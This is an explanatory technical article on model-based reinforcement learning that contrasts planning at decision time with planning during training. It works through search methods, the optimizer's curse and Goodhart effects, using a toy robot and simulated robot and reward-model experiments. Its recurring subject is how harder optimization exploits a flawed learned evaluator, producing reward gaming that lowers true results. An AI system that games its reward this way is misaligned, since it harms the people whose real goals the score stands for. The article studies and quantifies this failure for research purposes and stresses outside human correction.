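# Planning at decision time and planning during training: where a flawed learned evaluator gets exploited, and where people can inspect and correct it

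## What is the difference between planning when acting and planning during training?

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts to collect reward, learns a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses it to act better. In decision-time planning, the agent searches with the model from its current state to choose its next action. In background planning, it uses the model to generate or improve training data for a policy or a value function, which later picks actions without any search. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the distinction from chapter 8 of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. A survey, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), credits it to the same book.

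Both when acting and during training, a computer that plans ranks imagined courses of action by an estimated score and favours those with the highest scores. The scores come from a learned evaluator, which can be a reward model, a value function, or both, and which has errors. An optimizer that compares enough options will tend to settle on some that the evaluator overrates, so the true result falls short of the estimate or even gets worse. This is called evaluator exploitation.

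### A robot, two routes and a door

Suppose a robot has to drive back to its charging dock across six cells, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. It starts in A, and the dock is in C. There is a wall between B and E and a door between B and C. The robot therefore has two routes to the dock, A–B–C through the door in two moves or A–D–E–F–C around the wall in four. It loses one point for every move, including a move into a wall or a locked door, which leaves it where it was. It gains ten points when it reaches the dock.

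The state is the cell the robot stands in, and an action is a move up, down, left or right. The reward is the number attached to each step, and the return is the sum of rewards along a course of action. The true return is the return the robot actually gets under the objective its owners intend, which is 8 through the door (two moves at −1, plus 10) and 6 the long way round. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

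A value function estimates how much return is still to come. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the action value Q(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It has a recursive form, which nearly every algorithm below exploits: the value of an action is the reward of the next step plus the value of wherever that step leads. With the door open and sensible driving, B is worth 9, so moving right from A is worth −1 + 9 = 8. D is worth 7, so moving down from A is worth 6. (Most systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Here γ is 1.)

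The learned dynamics model predicts the next state, given a state and an action. For the robot, it is effectively a map showing that moving right from A leads to B and moving right from B leads to C.

### Searching from the current cell

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of imagined futures with the current state at its root. Each of its many passes selects a path through the tree, adds one node, evaluates that node and uses the result to update the nodes along the path. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing system built at DeepMind that uses a version of this search. MuZero stores several numbers for every action at every node, including N, the number of passes that have taken the action, and Q, the mean return of those passes. It also stores P, the policy prior, which is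 the probability that a learned policy gives the action and guides where the search looks first.

To select, the search starts at the root and at each node takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a)) · (c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)),

where ΣN counts the passes over all actions at that node, and the search first rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the logarithm stays close to zero during a search of a few hundred passes. What matters is the middle factor. It shrinks as an action collects visits and grows while the search neglects it, so a neglected action eventually gets another look.

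When the path runs off the edge of the tree, the dynamics model predicts the next state and the reward for getting there, and the search adds a node. The value function then scores that node. (Older versions played the game out from there with a simple fixed policy and used the result.) Backing up means adding the predicted rewards along the path to the score at its end,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv,

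and folding G into the mean Q of each action on the path.

Suppose the robot's value function gives B a value of 5 instead of 9. A pass that moves right from A expands B and backs up −1 + 5 = 4. A pass that moves down expands D, which is correctly valued at 7, and backs up −1 + 7 = 6, so the longer route looks better at first. A later pass moves right again, continues through the door to the dock, and backs up −1 + 9 = 8. The mean for "right" rises to 6 and approaches 8 with more passes like this one. Deeper search has replaced a bad estimate of B with predicted rewards, but the result now depends more on the model's prediction that the door will open.

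MuZero runs 800 search simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then samples an action with probabilities based on how often the search tried each action from the current state.

Tree search suits games with discrete moves. For robots that steer and push by continuous amounts, the usual method is model-predictive control (MPC). The planner optimizes a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, executes only the first, observes the result, and plans again. MPC methods differ in how they improve the sequence.

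The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples sequences at random, keeps the best-scored fraction (the elite) and refits the sampling distribution to it. Suppose the robot samples 100 sequences of four moves, with all directions equally likely and a sequence ending if it reaches the dock. About six of the hundred (one in sixteen) begin with two moves right and score 8. The next best waste one move by hitting a wall and score 7. If the elite is the top ten, about eight of them start with "right", so the next round samples "right" as the first move about 80% of the time instead of 25%. After a few rounds, nearly every sampled sequence leads to the door. The robot then drives to B and starts the procedure over from there.

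Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the sampled plans instead of selecting an elite. It gives plan i a weight proportional to exp(Ĵᵢ/λ), where Ĵᵢ is the plan's estimated return and λ is a temperature. If a plan through the door scores 8 and one around the wall scores 6, a temperature of 3 gives the higher-scored plan about twice the weight. At 0.01 the ratio is e²⁰⁰, so the average is effectively the top-scored plan. Temperature therefore sets the search strength, meaning how far the search moves from its proposals towards the plan with the highest score. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses a temperature of 3 as its gentle setting and 0.01 as its hard setting. At each step, its planner draws 256 proposals of 20 actions each by adding random noise to the plan of a policy cloned from recorded data.

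MPPI executes a weighted average of the plans it samples, and that average can be worse than any of them. For example, if the robot can steer freely, an equal-weight average of "go right" and "go down" takes it diagonally into the end of the wall. In their simulated robot tasks, Bakshi and Bose found that averaging did little harm to the true return. The largest loss was 0.15 standard deviations, on a window-opening task.

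### Training on simulated steps

Background planning moves this work away from the moment of choice, though not necessarily to a phase that ends before the agent goes into service. Dyna, an architecture that Sutton introduced around 1990, plans in between real steps. Its simplest form, Dyna-Q, keeps a table of action values and a second table that serves as the model. After each real step it does three things. It updates the value of the action just taken:

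Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where s′ is the state the action led to, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far the old value moves. It records in the model that a in s gave reward r and led to s′. Then, n times over, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the recorded outcome, and applies the same update as if the step had just happened again.

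The robot starts with all values at zero and α = 1, and happens to go through the door on its first trip. The real update for moving right from A gives −1, because B's values are still zero. The update for moving right from B gives 9. Without planning, the robot would begin its second trip with "right" at −1, below the three moves it has never tried from A, and would try one of those instead. With planning, one simulated update of the pair (A, right), made before the robot moves again, changes the entry to −1 + 9 = 8. On the second trip, the robot compares the four values for A in the table and goes right.

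Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that Dyna leaves the learning rule unchanged and uses the model only to add training data. The drawbacks, Zhao notes, are that such an agent cannot adapt its behaviour on the spot to the state it meets, and that its simulated steps typically start from states it has already visited.

Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, applies the idea to camera images and neural networks. As *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes it, a recurrent network compresses the history of observations into an internal state, then predicts the next internal state, the reward, and whether the episode continues. Two other networks, the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value function), learn from trajectories that the model generates. Training cycles through collecting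 real experience, fitting the model to it, and rolling the model forward for a limited number of steps while the actor chooses the actions. The critic learns to match the sum of the predicted rewards and its own estimate at the point where the trajectory stops. The actor learns to choose actions that increase that sum.

An imagined trajectory might start at D, pass through E and end at F. If the two predicted rewards are −1 each and the critic's value estimate for F is 9, the training target for D is their sum, 7. Training a value estimate on targets that contain other value estimates is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn about distant rewards from short trajectories, but it also carries any error in the estimate for F into the estimate for D. After training, the actor maps camera images to movements in a single pass through the network, without using imagined trajectories.

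### What is left after the action

Moerland and colleagues distinguish planning from reinforcement learning by what the algorithm stores. Planning, as they define it, stores a local solution that covers the states around the current one, while reinforcement learning stores a value function or policy for the whole state space. Alver and Precup distinguish two kinds of planning by how they use value estimates. A decision-time planner unrolls its model to compute local value estimates and usually discards them after choosing an action, while a background planner keeps improving a cached value estimator, well before the agent reaches most of the states it evaluates.

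Once the searching robot has moved to B, it can discard the tree or the 100 sampled sequences, though some tree searches keep the branch below the chosen action for the next move. The robot keeps the dynamics model, the reward model, and the value function if there is one, so an error in any of these recurs with every new search. In Dyna-Q and Dreamer, the results of planning persist. An overestimate that entered the table or the actor during training stays until a later update changes it, even if the model that caused it has since improved.

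The two kinds of planner also do their computing at different times. A background planner does it during training, so it can react quickly afterwards. A decision-time planner has to compute at every step, but it can respond at once when the goal or the map changes.

Many systems plan both when acting and during training. MuZero trains its policy and value function on the results of its own searches. TD-MPC, a control method, uses a learned policy to start its sampling and a learned value function to estimate what follows the end of each plan. Alver and Precup, who compare the performance of the two styles, classify any algorithm that searches when acting as decision-time planning, including MuZero. This label omits the role of training in a hybrid's errors, since mistakes in the evaluator that the search exploits can also be stored in the learned policy and value function.

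### Three sources of error

The robot can go wrong because its map, its estimate of future return, or its measure of what counts as good is wrong. These errors may look alike from outside, because in each case the robot takes a route that is worse than the planner estimated, but each needs a different fix.

Suppose somebody locks the door. Every planner above still sends the robot to B, with a predicted return of 8. The robot pushes right and stays in B. The dynamics model predicted C, so the observed outcome gives it a training example to correct the error. Learning dynamics is, as Moerland and colleagues say, essentially supervised learning, and each real step provides the correct answer. How fast the model corrects itself depends on its form. Dyna-Q's table keeps only the latest outcome, so it changes after one push. A table of frequencies, which estimates the chance of an outcome as its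 share of past tries, changes slowly. If the door had opened nine times before, the robot would need 36 failed pushes before going back and around the wall looked as good as pushing again.

However, acting corrects the dynamics model only where the agent goes. If the model represents the door as locked and somebody unlocks it, the robot still takes the long way round. Every prediction on that route is correct, so the error can last indefinitely. The agent discovers optimistic errors because they lead it to the places where the model is wrong, whereas pessimistic errors keep it away from those places.

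The value function can be wrong even when the map is perfect. If it rates E at 12 when E is worth 8, a search that stops at E scores the detour at −2 + 12 = 10, above the 8 for the door, so the robot takes the detour. From E it collects −1 and then 9, and training on this actual total of 8 lowers the estimate. MuZero learns its values this way. In board games, the training target is the final result. In Atari, it is ten steps of observed reward plus a search value for the rest, so part of the target is still an estimate. The correction works because the environment provides the true reward. If the rewards come from a learned reward model, the same procedure trains the value function to predict that model's scores accurately, including their errors.

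Whether acting also corrects the reward model depends on where the reward comes from. Atari games display a score, and MuZero trains its reward predictor on that score, just as it trains the rest of the network on what happened next. When reward can be observed like this, it makes sense to treat it as another output of the model. Moerland and colleagues do so, and say reward is usually the easier part to learn. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *World Models* that researchers often define a world model narrowly as a learned transition function plus a reward predictor.

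Many tasks have no score to observe, so developers train a reward model on human comparisons, in which people watch two clips of behaviour and say which is better. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers clip 1 at exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of the clips. Training adjusts the reward model until it fits the recorded choices. Those choices can be few and noisy. Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs for each of two simulated walking robots, and the labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for one robot and 64% for the other.

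Now suppose the floor in B has just been mopped. The owners would count tracks across it as a loss of five points, so the true return for the route through the door is 3, and the long way round is better at 6. No clip in the comparison set showed a wet floor, so the reward model scores the route through the door at 8. The robot drives through B, the door opens, and the robot docks. Every state matches the prediction. The same reward model scores both the plan and the completed trip, so both get 8, and the robot finds no error however many trips it makes. Replanning at every step does not help either, because the search starts from the correct current state but still uses the same evaluator.

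Correcting this error takes information from outside the loop, in practice from a person who sees the tracks and marks the trip as the worse of two. Bakshi and Bose isolated the problem by giving their planner the true simulator instead of a learned dynamics model, so any failure not due to the search itself had to come from the learned reward. Of the remedies they tried, new labels on the planner's own trajectories helped most. The true return could supply those labels in their experiments, but they note that a deployed robot has no such oracle and would need a person instead. That person can also be wrong, and Bakshi and Bose's method of setting the search strength from 100 ranked pairs of proposals cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with whoever ranks the pairs.

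The three errors are harder to separate in some systems. MuZero's developers train its internal states only to yield good predictions of reward, value and policy, so the states need not correspond to anything in the game. A wrong transition therefore shows up only as wrong numbers later on, not as a wrong cell on a map. Some newer robot systems generate the predicted future and the action that brings it about in one joint process. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists as a drawback of this design that errors in the dynamics become harder to tell from errors in the policy.

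## Why can harder optimization against a flawed evaluator lower the true result?

Picking the plan with the highest score can go wrong in two ways. The plan may disappoint by being worth less than its score, though it may still be better than a plan picked at random. The search may also do harm, if comparing more plans or following the scores more closely leads to a truly worse plan. Almost any error in an evaluator causes disappointment, but whether the search does harm depends on where the errors fall.

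### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies disappointment in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest case, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three alternatives are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten alternatives, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

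Ben-Haim gives a short proof that if each option's score is right on average, the top-scored option's score will, on average, equal or exceed its true value. The top-scored option has at least as high a score as the truly best option and at most as high a true value, so its score minus its true value is at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it averages zero or more for the top-scored one.

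The proof gives no reason to avoid the top-scored option. To see what search achieves, let the plans differ in true return. Each plan's true return J comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, and its score is Ĵ = J + e, where the error e is independent of J and has the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a spread of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the top score averages 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 2.5. Since J and e have the same distribution, each accounts for half of a high score on average:

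E[J | Ĵ] = Ĵ / 2.

The top-scored plan's true return therefore averages about 1.25. That is half its score, but a random plan averages 0, so the search has helped. With 256 plans, the top score averages 4.0 and the true return 2.0.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that when the true returns and the errors have different spreads, the true share of the score is the variance of the true returns divided by the sum of the two variances. It also points out that if independent noise were the only flaw, the true reward would always rise with the score. The gains would still get smaller as the number of candidates, N, grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the highest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N), which grows very slowly.

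Disappointment also shrinks when the options' true values are farther apart, because errors then change which option gets the highest estimate less often. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the best one gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces that figure to a simulation error.

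Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each score with the expected true value given that score. In the 16-plan example this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking or the choice. The remedy changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. If one plan scores 3 with an error spread of 1 and another scores 4 with an error spread of 2, the corrected estimates are 1.5 and 0.8, so the choice switches to the first plan. Ben-Haim notes that the probability distributions the correction requires are difficult to know.

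### A rare plan that the evaluator overrates

Now suppose that one plan in 100 is truly worth −5 but scores 6, and that the evaluator scores all the others correctly. The true returns of the others again have mean 0 and spread 1, so practically none of them scores above 6. If a pool of N plans contains an overrated one, the planner picks it and gets −5. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. Otherwise the planner gets the best of N correctly scored plans, which is worth M on average, so

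average true return = 0.99ᴺ · M − 5 · (1 − 0.99ᴺ).

For 16 plans, M is 1.77, and the average is 0.85 × 1.77 − 0.15 × 5 ≈ 0.76.

| Plans compared | Chance that the pool contains an overrated plan | Average top score | Average true return of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.23 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.39 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 47% | 4.08 | −1.14 |
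| 256 | 92% | 5.76 | −4.40 |

The true return peaks at eight plans and then falls, while the evaluator's top score keeps rising. With 256 plans, the true return is far worse than from picking a plan at random.

The usual test of a reward model, which measures how often it ranks two random plans correctly, would favour this evaluator over the noisy one. This evaluator ranks about 98% of pairs correctly, because it fails only when a pair includes an overrated plan. The noisy evaluator ranks only 75% correctly, because its errors are as large as the differences between plans. Yet searching harder against this evaluator eventually leads to very bad plans, while the noisy one keeps yielding better ones.

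Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why average accuracy says so little about best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Rank all possible candidates by score from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at rank u. The expected true value of the selected candidate is then

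V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the factor N · uᴺ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, about half the weight is on the top 1% of candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. They also show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ has little effect until N is around 1/δ. In the example, harm begins well before N = 100 because the loss from each overrated plan is large.

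Independent noise and rare overrated plans illustrate two of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the first regressional and the second extremal, and compares them to interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the evaluator's behaviour changes sharply outside the range where anyone has checked it. Optimization can also fail even without random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless problem in which a model that is accurate on average recommends exactly the treatment it misjudges, because the fitted curve has the wrong shape there.

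Bad plans can also win without a special group of them getting a fixed high score. It is enough for the evaluator to score bad plans more erratically than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse right and wrong answers whose scores follow two normal distributions. If right answers have the higher mean score (μ꜀ > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger spread (σ_w > σ꜀), selection first improves and then deteriorates. The best-scored wrong answer catches up with the best-scored right one at roughly

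n* = exp((μ꜀ − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ꜀)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the means differ by 2 and the spreads stay the same, n* is about 3,000. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore delay the problem from about seven samples to thousands, but not remove it. Yano and colleagues stress that n* is an approximate crossover, not the exact best number of samples.

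This reversal cannot happen if true returns and errors are jointly normal, even when they are correlated, because the expected true return then changes linearly with the score. More search either always helps or always hurts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that it helps whenever the true objective varies more than the error does. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true return and a correlation of −0.8 with it, the expected true return falls by a third of a point for each extra point of score, so even a little search does harm.

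It is uncertain how often real reward models give their highest scores to poor answers. Gui and colleagues examined many combinations of learned reward models and tasks with checkable answers, and found few failures, all in code generation. But they had only 32 answers per question, so their results can't show what happens with larger pools. In a separate test with 256 answers per maths problem, one reward model was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy was highest when the model selected from 4 answers, and 6 percentage points lower when it selected from all 256. The top 1% of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. The failure disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question had been, so the input format seems to have mattered more than the missing information.

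### How far the search moves

A planner can search harder by sampling more plans or by lowering a temperature. We can measure both by how far they shift the distribution of selected plans from the distribution of proposed plans. Let q be the distribution of proposed plans and p the distribution of selected plans. The weight w = p/q is the factor by which the search makes a plan more likely. Two common measures of the shift are the KL divergence, the average of log w under p, and the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of (w − 1)² under q.

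For best-of-N, both follow from the ranks. The highest of N draws lies below rank u with probability uᴺ, so w = N · uᴺ⁻¹. Integrating gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N and χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

KL grows like the logarithm of the number of plans, while √χ² grows like its square root. For 4, 16 and 256 plans, KL is 0.64, 1.84 and 4.55, and √χ² is 1.13, 2.69 and 11.3.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that the formulas are exact if scores are continuous and no two outputs share a score, and that they are upper limits under weaker conditions. For example, if a policy can produce only two equally likely plans, the true KL never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, however many samples the planner draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true KL levels off like this while the formula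 keeps rising.

### What the size of the error can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose use χ² to limit how far the evaluator can mislead a search. The true gain is the average of J under p minus its average under q, and the estimated gain is the same difference for Ĵ. An average under p equals an average under q with each plan multiplied by w, so

estimated gain − true gain = E_q[(w − 1) · e] = E_q[(w − 1) · (e − ē)],

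where E_q is the average over the proposals and ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing because w − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes of its two factors. For w − 1, this size is √χ². For e − ē, it is the spread of the error across the proposals, σₑ. Therefore

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ · √χ².

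An error that raises every score equally has no spread, so it does no damage. The worst case is an error proportional to w − 1, where the evaluator overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the search gives it.

The two examples have almost the same error spread, 1.00 for the noisy evaluator and 1.09 for the one with rare overrated plans. With 256 plans, the bound for the noisy evaluator is 11.3, but the actual gap between estimated and true gain is only 2.0 because the errors are scattered over good and bad plans. For the other evaluator, the gap is 10.05, almost equal to the bound of 10.1, because nearly all of its error is on the plans that the search selects. Its bound is lower because its overrated plans tie at a score of 6, which reduces √χ² from 11.3 to 9.2.

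The bound leads to a threshold. By the same inequality, the estimated gain is at most the spread of the scores times √χ². Subtracting the largest possible error leaves

guaranteed gain ≤ (score spread − error spread) · √χ².

If the error spread is at least as large as the score spread, no weighting of the plans can guarantee a gain, and the only way to rule out a loss is not to search. If the error spread is smaller, a gentle search can guarantee a gain by giving plans weights that increase linearly with their scores. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from these weights, with negative weights set to zero, at the temperature λ where λ · √χ² equals the error spread.

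In the rare-plan example, the error spread (1.09) is smaller than the score spread (1.16), so a small gain is still guaranteed. If two plans in 100 were overrated instead of one, the error spread would be 1.54 and the score spread 1.30, and a gain would no longer be guaranteed. Search could still help, since choosing the higher-scored of two plans would raise the average true return from −0.10 to 0.34. The threshold is based on the most damaging error of a given spread, and actual errors are often less damaging.

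Human comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to scale and offset, so Bakshi and Bose also restate the threshold in a form that doesn't depend on either. If scores and true returns are positively correlated across the proposals, a sufficiently gentle search is sure to improve true returns, though the size of the improvement isn't guaranteed. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't stand in for this correlation, and it didn't predict the correlation in their robot experiments.

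Hard search has much weaker guarantees. Putting all the weight on one plan from a pool of N proposals gives √χ² = √(N − 1), or about 16 for 256 plans. With the noisy evaluator's top score of 4.0, the guarantee is only 4 − 16 = −12, although the search actually gains 2 on average. More samples make the guarantee worse, because the highest of N normally distributed scores rises far more slowly than √N.

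Bakshi and Bose show that, for exponential weights like those of MPPI, optimizing harder by lowering the temperature raises the average true return of the weighted plans while scores and true returns are positively correlated under the current weights, and reduces it once that correlation turns negative. With exponential weights over all plans in the rare-plan example, the average true return peaks at 0.03, at a temperature of around 5, and drops to −3.3 at a temperature of 1. This is much worse than best-of-8 because exponential weights depend on how large the scores are, while best-of-N depends only on their order.

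### Heavy-tailed errors

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values relatively often, because the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When heavy-tailed errors are added to ordinary differences in plans' true value, an extreme score most likely comes from one huge error and is almost no evidence that the plan is good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the average true value to where it started. If the independent error has a light enough tail, the average true value keeps rising, without limit if the true value of the available options has no upper limit.

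When true values are bounded, Gui and colleagues find that the effect of selecting from more samples depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the selected sample approaches the best possible value. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off between the average of a random pick and the best possible value. With errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails, it eventually returns to the average of a random pick. This decline may appear only after many samples. In simulations of up to 512 samples, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear decline, but with a thinner-tailed version the true value was still rising at the end, although in theory it must eventually fall too.

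Heavy tails also make KL divergence unreliable as a safety limit. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close in KL to the policy it started from. Suppose that a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Making scores above 1,000 occur once in a thousand times, instead of once in a billion, raises the average score by about 1.5 at a KL of 0.013. Making scores above a million occur once in a million times gives the same increase at a KL of 0.00003. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an increase of 1.5 requires a KL of at least 1.1.

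The same changes are large by χ², which is about 1,000 in the first case and a million in the second. Bakshi and Bose's bound therefore still holds as long as the variance of the error is finite. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the bound gives no protection across the full distribution of plans.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model. This suggests light-tailed errors but does not prove them, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Since other researchers had already seen true quality fall under optimization, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in practice depend on quality. That would also explain how search can produce results worse than a random pick, which requires the evaluator to overrate plans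 that are worse than average. Independent heavy-tailed errors can erase the gains from search, but they cannot push results below a random pick.

### Where the maximization happens

A decision-time planner maximizes the evaluator's score over plans from one state. It draws a new pool of proposals at every step, so it can choose an overrated plan at any step. If the chance of choosing one is 4% per step, as with four plans in the example, and the pools are independent, the chance of choosing at least one in 50 steps is 87%.

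An agent that trains a policy on simulated experience maximizes over the policy's parameters. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses training on n randomly varied versions of a simulator. For any fixed policy, the average return over these versions is an unbiased estimate of its expected return over all versions. But the policy with the highest estimate benefits from the particular versions drawn. On average, its estimate is therefore at least as high as the best expected return any policy can achieve. This is the optimizer's curse, where the alternatives are all the possible settings of the policy's parameters.

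Training can accept a harmful change even when it tests only one candidate at a time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single change that makes a system worse by an amount d, measured with an error of spread d. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured effect would accept this one about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates the effect by 1.53d on average.

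Planning at decision time and planning during training can use the same mathematics. Developers often train a policy to maximize its learned reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. Mroueh shows that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). MPPI uses the same exponential weights, with β as the temperature, but training aims to build them into the policy for every state.

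The third place is inside the value update, where the Dyna-Q rule takes the maximum over the estimated values of the next actions. The maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which moving right from state A ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to state B, which has many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a spread of 1, so moving left is the worse choice.

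Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once. The highest estimate averages −0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44, and the update passes this value back to A, where moving left now looks much better than moving right. Even after 100 tries of every action, which reduce the noise in each estimate to 0.1, the highest estimate still averages about 0.05. The agent needs several hundred tries of each action before that average drops below zero.

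## How does search at the moment of action exploit a learned evaluator?

Two preprints from November 2026 measure what happens when a planner searches with a flawed evaluation, and each isolates one kind of error. Bakshi and Bose study errors in a learned reward and plan on the true simulator. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, study errors in a learned dynamics model, which predicts where each plan ends, and score plans by the distance from that predicted end to a goal image. Both studies use only simulated robots.

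### Learned rewards on the true simulator

Bakshi and Bose's main tasks are two running tasks, HalfCheetah (a two-legged robot) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), and three robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, sliding a plate and opening a window. On the drawer and plate tasks, the cloned policy that supplies MPPI's starting plan already succeeds in every run, having learned from ten scripted demonstrations.

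Crowdworkers labelled the clips of the running robots. For the arm, a simulated judge labelled up to 2,000 pairs of clips and agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of them. The two researchers also labelled some pairs, watching the clips side by side in random order. On the first 300 drawer pairs, the person labelling could not tell the clips apart in 18% and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest.

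The table gives average true returns over 10 or 20 runs, with the share of successful runs in brackets. As before, gentle search uses a temperature of 3 and hard search uses 0.01.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no search | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
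| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

On HalfCheetah, harder search lowers the true return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but raises it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. So the same search can improve on the cloned policy when the scores are right. Hopper is weaker evidence because harder search also lowers the return with the true reward, from 575 to 396. This happens because the robot tends to fall over and a 20-step plan is too short to include the fall.

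Harder search hurts most on the drawer task when the reward model is trained on human labels. Gentle search opens the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stays shut in all 20. Training on both researchers' labels, 500 pairs in all, doesn't help. On the plate task, though, human labels do better than synthetic ones. Under hard search, a reward model trained on human labels scores 1,066, against 499 for one trained on synthetic labels for the same pairs.

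More labels help on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raises the drawer return from 899 to 948, but the plate return still falls from 977 to 319.

The effect doesn't depend on MPPI or on perfect dynamics. Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N selection of single actions with an evaluator trained on 500 synthetic pairs. With 16 or more candidates, the chosen action did much worse than one random candidate (530 against 755 on the drawer, 375 against 878 on the plate). With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every N. A CEM planner that did best with the true reward did worst with the learned ones on the arm, and never succeeded on the plate task. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator with a learned dynamics model, harder search still lowered the return on HalfCheetah (377 to 255) and on the drawer (842 to 650). With a reward model that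 scores camera images, the planner opened the drawer in one of ten runs.

### Where search helped

On the window task, search improved the result at every label budget, from 295 to between 375 and 392. The reason lies in the noise that the planner adds to an already fairly good plan. It makes most proposals worse than that plan, and selection has to win back the loss before it can gain anything. Bakshi and Bose prove that, with deterministic dynamics, the planner's episode return differs from the cloned policy's by a sum over steps:

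difference in return = Σ (selection gain − cost of noise + effect of averaging + horizon gap).

The selection gain is how much better the weighted plans truly are than the average proposal. The horizon gap is the part of the first action's effect on the episode that the 20-step return leaves out.

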